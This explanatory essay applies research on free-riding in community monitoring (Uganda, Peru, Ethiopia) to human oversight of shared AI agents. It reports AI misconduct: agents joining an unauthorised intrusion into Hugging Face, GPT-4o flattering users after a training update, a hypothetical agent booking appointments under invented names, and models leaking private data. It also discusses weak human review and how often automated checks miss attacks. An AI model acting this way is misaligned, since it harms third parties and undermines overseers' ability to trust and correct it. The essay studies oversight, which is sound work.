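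Team members could not fine or remove their leader, so they could punish her only by shrinking the revenue they shared with her. Just under half of the teams came close to full investment where monitoring was free, and fewer than a quarter did where it was costly. Some leaders took too much, and others refused to monitor. In a version without a leader, monitoring began automatically once the team's revenue covered its cost, and investment rose quickly towards the maximum. Boosey and colleagues warn that this version differed in more than one respect, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by the leader's power to take money. But it suggests that teams can cope with the cost of monitoring when nobody in charge of it can profit at their expense.

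A shared bonus also gives employees no financial reason to object to misconduct that does not affect the bonus. If a Continental manager had taken kickbacks from a caterer, the planes could still have left on time, and every employee would still have received $65.

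## Park revenues and forest patrols: appointing someone to watch

Continental's ground staff could spot a slow colleague without looking for him. Villagers who suspect an official of stealing from a building project have to spend time investigating, and then somebody has to confront him. An outside organisation can take over part of this work. In Uganda, researchers collected villagers' observations and passed them to senior officials. In Peru, a charity paid a few people in each community to keep watch on everyone's behalf.

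### Gorilla money

About 20,000 foreign tourists visit Bwindi National Park in western Uganda each year, mostly to see mountain gorillas. The park shares some of their entrance fees with the 91 villages along its boundary. The programme aims to give each village about $1,300 a year. That is $6.50 for each of the village's roughly 200 households, whose average income is below $300 a year. Residents elect a committee, which holds a meeting and chooses a project such as goats or water tanks.

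The money then passes through the district and subcounty governments before it reaches a contractor. Park officials once estimated that up to 80 per cent of it went astray. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* (Buntaine and Daniels, 2020) describes how everyone along this chain can blame somebody else. District officials leave the work to the subcounties, and subcounty officials say they rely on local committees for advice. Contractors reportedly bribe committee members to collect payment for work they haven't done.

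Buntaine and Daniels argued in an earlier version of the paper, *Diffuse Responsibility Undermines Public Oversight* (2019), that corruption persists where many officials share responsibility for oversight. Such officials can leave the work to one another, much as the cooperative's residents do. Buntaine and Daniels therefore wanted to tell one senior official in each district about specific problems, so that he would feel bound to deal with them. They chose the chief administrative officer, who oversees all the district's spending and can discipline its staff.

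They had already signed up 4,119 residents to a free telephone service. In 46 randomly chosen villages, subscribers received regular recorded messages naming their village's approved project and its budget, which they could not easily have learned elsewhere. The service also asked them five times how the project was going. In the other 45 villages, subscribers received health advice. The researchers compiled the answers into monthly reports that highlighted any village where most respondents had noticed a problem. The park's chief warden certified the reports, and his staff hand-delivered four of them to each of the three chief administrative officers.

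Inspectors then visited all 91 villages, and interviewers questioned about 20 residents in each.

| Outcome | Villages with reports | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| Approved projects at least partly carried out | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| Items photographed, where a project gave out things such as goats (0 to 10) | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Residents who said an approved project had been carried out | 87.0% | 92.5% |
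| Residents' satisfaction with how the work was done (0 to 3) | 1.99 | 2.02 |

Buntaine and Daniels tested only for improvement and found none. The first two gaps in the table are so large that they would probably have been statistically significant in a test for harm. But with a dozen outcomes, some large gaps can arise by chance, and it isn't clear how reports that nobody acted on could have made projects worse.

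All three chief administrative officers told the researchers they had not seen the reports, but the park authority had explained the reports to each of them by telephone and in person, and they had acknowledged receiving them. One said his assistant had told him there was "nothing big to attend to". Buntaine and Daniels suspect that the officers avoided reading the reports because knowing about a problem would have made them responsible for it. Inaccurate reporting is a less likely explanation, since a check of ten villages found that residents had reported delays correctly.

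### Complaints that were harder to ignore

Follow-up interviews revealed three cases in which the messages led residents to complain openly and the officers acted. In Kashekyera, residents knew that they were due goats and how much money the park had allocated for them. One evening the subcounty chief offered them a smaller amount in cash and said that anyone who refused it would get nothing. Some refused and called the park authority, which told them to complain to the chief administrative officer. That officer brought the subcounty chief to the village, where residents pointed at the chief and described what he had done. The chief was eventually suspended for several months and transferred.

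In Kahurire, the park had allocated 23 million shillings, but the subcounty chief told residents to expect 15 million. He apparently meant to send the rest to a school project in another village. Residents complained, the chief lost his job, and the village got funding for its project. In the third case, five villages had pooled their money for a tourism centre, but the contractor decided to use it to finish a nearby health centre. The contractor fled when the district auditor began a review, and the tourism centre remained unbuilt.

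The goats resemble the wages in Java, because each beneficiary was personally owed something. The other two projects were shared, and people complained about them anyway. Each household's share of the loss may still have been large enough to matter. If Kahurire has the average 200 households, the missing 8 million shillings came to 40,000 per household, or about 70 per cent of the average monthly income reported by people around the park. Residents also knew the exact budget and had a sympathetic authority to call.

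The monthly reports had contained similar bad news about all three projects. Residents had therefore already done the monitoring, with almost no effort, but the officers acted only when people were willing to put their names to a complaint. These are three stories from interviews, so they can't show how often open complaints fail.

### Paid patrols in Peru

A community in the Peruvian Amazon can own more forest than its members can easily watch. In the experiment reported in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021), the average community had 486 people and about 65 square kilometres of land. Outsiders, including loggers, settlers and coca growers, do most of the clearing there. But community leaders said that these outsiders often had agreements with a resident or a family, who kept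 the agreements secret from everyone else.

Rainforest Foundation US, a charity, worked with indigenous federations to run the programme. They drew lots in public to choose 39 of 76 communities. Each chosen community selected three members, who received training, smartphones and monthly alerts showing where satellites had detected tree loss. These monitors were paid to patrol once a month, though the article does not give the amount. Their pay did not depend on how many clearings they reported or on what happened to the forest. The community decided whether to confront the culprits, call the authorities or do nothing.

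| Period and communities | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year, all | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| First year, more threatened half | −22.0 hectares | −46.3 to +2.3 |
| Second year, all | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 |

Rainforest Foundation (2021) announced that deforestation had fallen by 52 per cent in the first year and 21 per cent in the second. Those are the best estimates, but every interval in the table includes zero. Even the planned one-sided test for the first year gave a p-value of 0.06. The reduction was concentrated in the more threatened communities, probably because the others had little deforestation to prevent.

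Three of the 39 communities never took part, but the estimates include them. One was heavily involved in the timber trade and did not want monitors. The other two were so close to illegal activity that staff could not reach them safely. The programme may therefore have had a larger effect in the communities where it operated than the averages show, but it did not reach some of the places that needed it most.

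The monitors may have worked just as hard in the second year, even though the effect was smaller. Slough and colleagues found signs that a government campaign against coca had reduced clearing in the most threatened communities without monitors, which would have narrowed the gap between them and the monitored communities. In the first year, the number of clearings reported each month had doubled although the monitors walked no further, so they were apparently learning where to look.

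### What the other residents did

Residents of communities with paid monitors became less willing to contribute to patrols, offering on average about a quarter of a standard deviation less compensation to people who patrolled. They were also less likely to rely on assemblies or group patrols to find out what was happening in the forest. About 91 per cent could name at least one monitor, and the share who regarded monitors as the authority over the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in the other communities.

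Pay does not seem to have destroyed public spirit here. Only the monitors received money, and the other residents valued the forest as much as before and were no less likely to attend community assemblies. Slough and colleagues conclude that residents handed the monitors a job they had been doing badly because too many of them left it to others. Villagers in Java may have responded to the promise of a government audit in the same way.

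This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody keeps paying for it. An equal share of the 8.4 hectares saved in the first year would be about 170 square metres per resident, which gives residents little reason to join a patrol through 65 square kilometres of forest. If the charity left, the community would need volunteers or its own fund, but residents had become less willing to support patrols. The researchers measured forest loss only while the programme was running, so nobody knows whether the patrols would have continued without it.

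### The same idea in six countries

The Peruvian experiment was one of six that researchers designed together. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues combined results from 400 communities with monitors and 347 without. The monitors watched forests in Peru, Liberia and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and polluted waterways in Chinese cities. Monitoring modestly reduced people's use of the resource and modestly increased their knowledge of it and satisfaction with it.

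The combined estimate was smaller than the one from Peru but much more certain, with a p-value below 0.005 according to the Peruvian study. This makes it less likely that the promising result from Peru was due to chance.

In a policy brief with the same title as the combined study, Purohit reports that in five of the countries, at least 80 per cent of communities kept up their monitoring in every quarter of the year. In Brazil, far fewer began, and more dropped out as the year went on. The organisations running the programme there had fewer people on the ground, and some communities couldn't use the measuring equipment. Monitors evidently need support as well as pay.

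Appointing monitors made other people less willing to protect the resource in Peru but more willing in Liberia, and had no consistent effect overall. The researchers attribute the difference to the institutions that communities already had. A community with its own patrols may replace them with paid ones, while one without patrols may learn from the monitors that the problem is worth some effort.

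These trials can't show how much the pay contributed, because the communities with monitors also received training, equipment and regular information. The monitors mostly watched neighbours, companies or intruders. An official with power over the monitors would be harder to watch, and in Bwindi, where officials were the problem, reports alone had no measurable effect.

### When able people won't stand

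Close monitoring might also discourage good people from becoming agents. Grossman and Hanlon (2014), in *Do Better Monitoring Institutions Increase Leadership Quality in Community Organizations?*, developed this argument with data from farmer associations in Uganda. An American aid project had helped about 60,000 farmers form more than 200 of these associations (Grossman 2011, *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*). The members elect leaders to provide shared services.

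A leader may do very little if nobody monitors her. Monitoring makes her put in more effort, but it also makes the job less attractive, especially to able farmers, who could earn more by spending the time on their own business. *Monitoring and management of common property resources*, a study of forest groups in Ethiopia, assumes that members already know who is able and that the difficulty is persuading those people to stand for leader.

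Suppose a leader's value to the association is her ability multiplied by her weekly hours. An able farmer with a score of 3 works two hours if nobody watches and four if members check on her occasionally, so occasional checks raise her value from 6 to 12. Under strict monitoring she would have to work six hours, so she refuses to stand. The association instead elects someone with a score of 1.5, who works the six hours and whose value is 9. The association does best with moderate monitoring, as Grossman and Hanlon predict.

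Their data covered 1,554 farmers in 50 associations, according to *Effectiveness of community empowerment groups*, a page from IGERT, the American research training programme that supported the project. According to the same page, they developed their formal model after seeing initial findings, so the farmers may not be a fully independent test of it. They also compared associations that already differed in how closely they monitored their leaders. Some associations might have adopted strict monitoring because they had had bad leaders, in which case the monitoring would not be what kept able candidates away.

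*Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management* reports that, in later work on the Ethiopian forest groups, formal monitoring discouraged educated and experienced people from leading, particularly where they had more to lose by taking the job. It also made leaders work harder, and this effect was larger, which suggests that the danger of losing good candidates is limited. An association worried about this could raise its leaders' pay rather than reduce monitoring.

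### A euro from every household

The Peruvian communities did not have to raise the monitors' pay themselves, but the housing cooperative could easily raise a bookkeeper's. A levy of 1 euro on each of the 500 households would pay for ten checks at 50 euros each. No household would check even one invoice alone, but if the manager signs ten contracts a year like the one for the roof, the bookkeeper's checks would save the residents 30,000 euros on average, or 60 per household.

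The levy would have to be compulsory. Each euro pays for a fiftieth of a check and saves the residents 60 euros in total, but the person who contributed it saves only 12 cents. A selfish resident would therefore vote for a levy that binds everyone but would not donate voluntarily.

The bookkeeper might also take a bribe. If she charges exactly what her evening is worth, she loses nothing when the residents dismiss her. Suppose the manager offers her 1,000 euros to overlook a padded invoice, there is a one in five chance that the residents will find out, and she would otherwise have 50 more invoices to check over the next five years. If money is all she cares about, she will refuse only if

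0.2 × 50 × (pay − 50) > 1,000,

so the residents must pay her more than 150 euros per check. Ten checks would then cost each household about 3 euros a year, which is still a bargain.

The residents could save money by paying a second bookkeeper 50 euros per check to re-check five of the ten invoices at random. If she always spotted a bribe, the chance of discovery would rise to one in two, and the first bookkeeper would need only a little over 90 euros per check. The total would be about 1,150 euros a year, or 2.30 per household. The manager could bribe the second bookkeeper as well, but would then have to pay two people.

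### Volunteers, paid members and outsiders

Each way of paying for monitoring leaves somebody able to free-ride and somebody worth bribing.

| Who monitors, and who pays | Who may free-ride | Who may take a bribe | Who monitors the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, unpaid | Members who leave the work to them | A volunteer, who has no wage to lose | Other members, if they happen to notice |
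| Members, paid from the common fund | Members who dodge the levy | The paid member, especially if the agent is a friend or controls her pay | All the members, each with a diluted stake |
| Outsiders, paid by a third party | The whole group, at the payer's expense | The outsider, or an official who receives her findings | The payer, if it takes an interest |

Volunteers suit work that is quick or that somebody enjoys. They are also hard for the agent to control, since he can't cut their pay. But they can stop whenever they like, and the person most eager to volunteer may be a friend of the agent or somebody who wants his job.

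Members who are paid to monitor know the place and the people, which helps them notice things but also exposes them to pressure. A forest monitor in Peru, for example, might discover that her cousin had let the loggers in. In the Ethiopian experiment, internal monitoring did not raise incomes on average. Researchers had helped groups of at most 30 people assign the monitoring to particular members, and had made it easier to replace a bad leader. Members got 20 to 25 per cent of their income from the forest, so they had good reason to care. According to the study, local elites usually have a role in the groups' own monitoring committees, and some of its tests could have missed a real effect.

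The Peruvian monitors were members paid by an outside charity, so they don't fit into just one row of the table. The same is true of most monitors in the six-country trial. These experiments therefore offer little evidence on whether a community would tax itself to pay for monitoring. The laboratory groups that could pay their own leader to fine free riders come closer to testing this, but their results were mixed.

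Outside monitors have fewer friends in the village, but whoever pays them may have other priorities. A charity may move to another region when its grant runs out. An AI company that pays people to monitor its own system may prefer not to hear bad news. At Bwindi, the officials with the power to act on the reports said they hadn't read them.

If an outside body does most of the monitoring, members may also stop reporting what they see. *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (He, Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) simulated a population in which an outside institution paid for inspections, but anyone who reported a free rider bore a cost. When contributions were very productive, people reported less, and the institution had to inspect more often to drive out free-riding. In one comparison, it needed to catch 74 per cent of free riders rather than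 48 per cent. The model largely assumes this result, because its rules make people certain to report only when they get back less than they put in. The assumption is still plausible. For example, few residents of a housing cooperative probably want to check the roofer's invoices if the roof has never leaked.

The satellite alerts in Peru could give residents an easy way to check on the monitors. A resident who suspects that a patrol has ignored her neighbour's clearing can compare the patrol's reports with the map, without walking into the forest. The alerts miss small clearings, and they can't show who made a deal with the loggers. But a monitor who has taken money to overlook a large clearing would have trouble explaining why it is on the map but not in her report.

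## People who share an AI system: what carries over

Voters can dismiss a mayor, and a court can fine him. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an AI system can't be held accountable in this way. Any penalty has to fall on the company that supplies the system or the organisation that uses it. The people who benefit from the system can still check its work, complain about it or stop using it, but each can leave this to somebody else.

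There seems to be no published experiment that varies how users share an AI system's benefits and measures how closely they then watch it. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems outside the laboratory. An experiment with a similar method, *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), tests whether people will pay to reduce the earnings of others who used AI for a task, but this punishes the user rather than the AI. Conclusions about shared AI systems therefore have to rest on studies of how people check automated work, and on analogies with villages, towns and companies.

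### Colleagues, customers and outsiders

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a task, act through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and check the result before its next step. People can share an agent in several ways, and the way they share it affects what they lose when it goes wrong.

A team may share a single AI agent, such as one that does all of an office's purchasing. This resembles the housing cooperative, except that the employer usually bears the loss. An employee on a fixed salary loses nothing when the agent overpays for printers, so she has no financial stake in its purchases even if her team is small.

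Although the users of a consumer service have no common fund and most never meet, they all use the same model. They therefore share its faults, and when one user gets a fault corrected, all of them benefit.

An agent can also serve its users by harming other people. Suppose a firm's agent gets the staff earlier doctor's appointments by booking dozens under invented names and cancelling the spares. Other patients wait longer, and the staff have the same reason to keep quiet as the Spanish voters who profited from illegal building.

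### Two people checking one machine

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. It is more likely when nobody can trace a result to one member of the team. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether it also happens when the teammate is a robot. Participants looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards.

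*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes laboratory studies that provide the closest evidence on diluted responsibility for an automated system. People who worked in pairs cross-checked the system's decisions less than people who worked alone, much as each victim of theft in the Zurich experiment was less likely to act when there were more victims. In one of the studies, the two members of a pair together did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

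People are more inclined to loaf when their partner performs well, and some studies found that they work harder to make up for a poor one. If people treat an AI agent like a human partner, they will check it least when it is usually right, so each of its rare errors will be more likely to go uncaught. However, these studies varied how many people were responsible, not how many shared the gains, so they support the argument that diluted stakes weaken oversight only by analogy.

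Organisations rely on people to check AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields. Of these systems, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation.

People may not look carefully at what an AI system does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they receive from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But in about a quarter of interactive sessions, users had switched off the requests from the start.

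*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that weak review by users had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the agent's request for approval showed a command without making its effect clear. Since people rarely write a report when nothing goes wrong, the numbers can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

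People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced routine checks with occasional ones when something looked unusual. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also adjusted their oversight to the risk and importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

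### The hundredth request

People who oversee an agent alone also miss a lot, even though they have nobody to free-ride on. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

The testers had little at stake, because they were working in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. People might guard their own files better. But the testers' attention apparently declined during a session even though their stake stayed the same. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

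People pay more attention to questions they care about. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, the difference suggests that people will read a proposal for the whole job but not every small step in it.

Effort doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. Unlike a resident who skips the cooperative's invoices and knows she hasn't read them, these participants thought they had checked enough.

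The pL/n model assumes that a person who puts in the effort c achieves the reduction p. With AI agents, p may be close to zero for someone who clicks through a long series of requests, even if she has a lot to lose. Raising her stake won't help much unless it also changes what she looks at and how much time she has to look at it.

### When users reward the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval contributed to this behaviour.

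OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses and making highly rated ones more likely. For this update, it added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The company believes the new rating and other changes together weakened the influence of the main rating, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no formal test for flattery, and it sided with the users. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

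A thumbs-down is a very easy form of oversight. It takes a second, nobody can retaliate, and it can make similar answers less likely in future. Villagers in Java filled in anonymous comment forms in large numbers because complaining was easy. But ease only helps when people want to complain, and many ChatGPT users were pleased with the faulty answers, which benefited them directly by praising them.

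The comparison with shared proceeds has limits. Each user enjoyed her own flattering answers and would have enjoyed them just as much if she had been the only customer, so her enjoyment did not depend on sharing. The flattery could also harm many users. Someone whose assistant praises a reckless business plan may feel good at first and later lose her savings.

Users may not have recognised the flattery. A user who takes praise for an honest opinion doesn't realise anything is wrong, unlike a Spanish voter who knows about an illegal estate and re-elects the mayor anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research suggesting that this happens often. In one study, flattering models endorsed users more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted the models. Their trust suggests they hadn't noticed the flattery, since few people would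 trust an adviser they knew was flattering them. In another study, people rated conversations favourably even when their beliefs or actions were becoming less aligned with reality.

User feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse the update, so users helped reveal a problem they had also helped create. People may judge a single answer differently from the model's general behaviour.

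It would be harder to rely on the staff with the early doctor's appointments to complain, because they would know exactly what they were getting and would suffer none of the harm. The complaint would have to come from the clinic or its other patients, who may not know which firm's agent made the bookings.

### Whose agent, and whose mistake?

We can mostly only guess how far people see an AI system's mistakes as their own loss. Employees may see a wasted purchasing budget as the firm's money rather than their own, just as residents might see a stolen grant as the city's. In the experiments with taxes and windfalls, whether people saw the money as their own made a modest difference to what they said and very little to what they did when acting took effort.

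Confusion about responsibility is probably a bigger problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, found that when several people use the same assistant, it can become unclear whose files the assistant may open and on whose behalf it made a decision. Reid and colleagues describe organisations whose records show what a shared agent did but not who asked for it.

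Suppose a shared purchasing agent orders 30 laptops at twice the usual price. If the record names only the agent, 400 employees can each assume that somebody else needed 30 laptops. If it names the woman who asked for three, she will know at once that the order is wrong, and her manager will know whom to ask. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, one person has a clear stake in the mistake, as a Javanese labourer had in his wages. Reid and colleagues say that organisations can already record who made a request by using mature technical standards.

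Users also see little of what a shared agent does for others. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models with simulated colleagues who had different levels of authority. In one task, a chief executive's instructions might conflict with an engineer's. In another, the model had to keep salary records from people who weren't allowed to see them. Even leading models often failed to follow the right priorities when users disagreed, and they disclosed more private information as conversations went on.

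An employee whose salary leaked to a colleague in this way might never find out, because she doesn't see the colleague's conversation. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, each user learned only the outcome of her own requests and any authorised changes to shared information. This arrangement is sensible for privacy, but it means no user can see the whole pattern. The study tested models, not people, so it doesn't show how much real colleagues would notice.

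Giving somebody access to everything may leave them with more than they can review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when there is consistently more material than reviewers can handle. AI makes this likely, because anybody can produce more output with almost no effort while the number of qualified readers grows slowly. The suggested remedy is to limit how much reaches the reviewers.

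Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people in something like this position. They gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants said it would have helped to understand their tasks and responsibilities clearly, and to know more about what the AI was good and bad at so that they could choose where to look.

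Systems that seem equally good can need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. One possible reason is that reviewers can go straight to a system's mistakes if it gives some warning when an answer is uncertain.

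### What a provider can see and do

A company that runs an AI service can look for patterns across millions of conversations, whereas a village council can't watch every road at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting a single output as it appears from monitoring a system's behaviour over weeks and retraining it. A user can do only the first, because one flattering answer looks like a compliment, and it takes a large sample to show that the model compliments nearly everyone.

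A correction can also reach everyone. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o for all its users in about 24 hours, whereas every Spanish town had to deal with its own mayor. This makes a useful report very valuable to the users as a group. Suppose a fault costs each of 10 million users 50 cents, and a careful report takes ten minutes of one user's time, worth 5 euros, and raises the chance of a correction by one in 10,000. The report is worth 500 euros to the users together but only a two-hundredth of a cent to the person who writes it. A selfish user won't write it, but one who values a stranger's euro at slightly more than a cent of her own money will, and there are surely some users like that among 10 million.

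However, the provider earns money when people enjoy the service, so it has the least reason to look for faults that users enjoy. OpenAI knew about the expert testers' doubts but gave more weight to users' satisfaction. A provider that monitors its own system is also like the cooperative's manager choosing his own bookkeeper.

Users can respond to a fault by switching to another service. Unlike punishment, switching isn't a shared good, because a user who switches escapes the fault whatever the others do. But one cancelled subscription hardly affects a large provider, and the users who notice a problem first may be the first to leave, which leaves the service with customers who are less likely to object. Users also won't leave over a fault they like, and office workers may not be able to switch if their employer chose the agent.

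Part of the checking can be automatic. Anthropic tested a program that examines each of Claude Code's actions and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that were also given to human testers. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point.

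These are a company's figures for its own product, and the people it outperformed did not know the code and had no reason to care. The commands were also clearly dangerous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated checkers missed some violations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Apollo Research, an outside firm, tested the program against synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7 per cent of them after improvements. Anthropic itself recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

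An automated check avoids the fatigue and free-riding that can weaken human oversight. But someone still has to verify that the check works, and for most users that will be the company that built both the check and the AI system.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 shows that central monitoring can be slower than an injured party to detect harm by agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that about 700 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible.

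OpenAI ran the agents and was in the best position to watch them. Hugging Face could see only its own systems, but the intrusion was into those systems, so it didn't share the loss with thousands of others or wonder whether somebody else would investigate. This fits the argument from diluted stakes, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that an intrusion is easier to notice from inside the affected systems. The agents had no ordinary users at the time, so the case provides no evidence about whether users would have raised the alarm.

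Outsiders often hear about such failures late or never. Reid and colleagues write that the main public databases of AI incidents record harms only after they become public, and that companies worry about their reputations. Failures that a company discovers and contains internally are largely missing, although these may be the most useful to learn from. A firm that publishes a near miss embarrasses itself so that every other firm using similar agents can learn from it. Free-riding can therefore weaken oversight among the companies that use AI, even if each one watches its own agents carefully.

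### Four hundred employees and one purchasing agent

A hypothetical firm has 400 employees and one agent that places 1,000 orders a month. Twenty of these orders are bad, perhaps because the agent chose the wrong quantity or an overpriced supplier, and each bad order wastes 400 euros. The firm divides whatever remains of its purchasing budget equally among the staff, so the monthly loss of 8,000 euros costs each employee 20 euros.

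An automated check flags 60 orders a month, including ten of the bad ones. The firm holds these for a day, during which any employee may look at the list and cancel an order. Going through the list takes two hours of an employee's time, worth 60 euros. An employee who does this saves the staff 4,000 euros in total, but her own share is 10 euros, so she ends up 50 euros worse off. Self-interested employees would go through the list only if the firm had 66 employees or fewer.

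A kind employee might do it anyway at first, but after a few months she may start to wonder why it is always her. A conscientious person who looks at the list also can't tell whether a colleague has already dealt with it.

If the firm appoints one employee as reviewer and counts the two hours as paid work, the review costs each member of staff 15 cents and saves each of them 10 euros. The appointment also makes clear who is responsible for the review. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as requiring explicit assignment. One of their examples is a hospital where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses made with the help of AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act, which will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. A purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk,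 so the firm would have to appoint a reviewer on its own initiative.

The reviewer's success depends heavily on what she has to read. The table compares four arrangements. Its figures use the testers' catch rates from Anthropic's study, which are 17 per cent of bad orders among the first 50 a person sees and 5 per cent after that. They also include 15 seconds for approving an order that the automated check hasn't selected.

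| Arrangement | Working time per month | Bad orders stopped, out of 20 | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may read the flagged list, and nobody does | none | 0 | €0 |
| One reviewer approves all 1,000 orders in a row | 4.2 hours | 1.1 | about €450 |
| Each employee approves her own orders | 4.2 hours | 3.4 | €1,360 |
| One reviewer reads the 60 flagged orders | 2 hours | 10 | €4,000 |

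The percentages come from dangerous computer commands and may be quite wrong for office supplies. The last row also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad order on a short list when she has two minutes for each. But the order of the middle rows suggests that a firm that appoints a reviewer and sends her everything may do worse than one that leaves approval to 400 employees, because each employee checks only two or three orders a month and doesn't tire of it. An employee is also more likely than a stranger to remember that she asked for three laptops.

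The reviewer has to read the orders, though. When she approves one unread, she saves 12.5 cents' worth of time and loses only about a third of a cent in expected gains. A firm could combine the two arrangements by asking employees to confirm large orders they requested and sending the flagged ones to the reviewer.

Reid and colleagues recommend several measures that would help her. The firm can limit how many orders she handles and slow the agent down if the queue grows. It can add known bad orders to her list to see whether she catches them. It should also give her the power to stop the agent, since a reviewer isn't much protection if she can only approve orders or complain to a manager who wants them out by Friday.

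None of this would work for the doctor's appointments, because the staff would not want a reviewer. As with illegal building in Spain, oversight would have to come from outside the group.

### A country that lives on AI revenue

If AI systems came to do most of the work in an economy, a government could tax the companies that own them and pay every citizen an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that they would have less reason to do so as AI replaced human labour, even if nobody planned it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument, comparing AI with oil in countries where rulers can prosper without investing in their populations.

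The experiments with taxes and windfalls address only part of this worry, because they tested how much citizens care about public money. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, are more concerned with leverage, since citizens may care a great deal about how the government treats them and still have nothing to withhold from it.

Suppose a government gets 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a quarter of all workers strike for a month. It loses about 1.9 per cent of its annual revenue, besides the wider damage to the economy. If it instead gets 90 per cent from AI companies and 10 per cent from wages, the same strike costs it about 0.2 per cent. Strikers who live on a monthly government payment also risk losing it.

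One reply is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Alaskans do nothing to earn their oil dividend, yet politicians compete to promise them more of it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Citizens with courts, a free press and real elections might therefore keep control of a government that no longer needs their work.

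The reply is a good one for countries that already have such institutions, but it doesn't show how long those institutions would last. Alaskans could not undo the dividend cut of 2016, but most working-age residents have other income and can move to another state. A population that depended entirely on AI revenue would have more to lose from a similar cut and fewer ways to respond.

Citizens might keep more leverage if they owned voting shares in the AI companies instead of receiving a payment from the state. The government could not then cut them off just by changing its budget. But in a country of 10 million shareholders, each would hold a ten-millionth of the votes, so few would think it worth their time to read the accounts.
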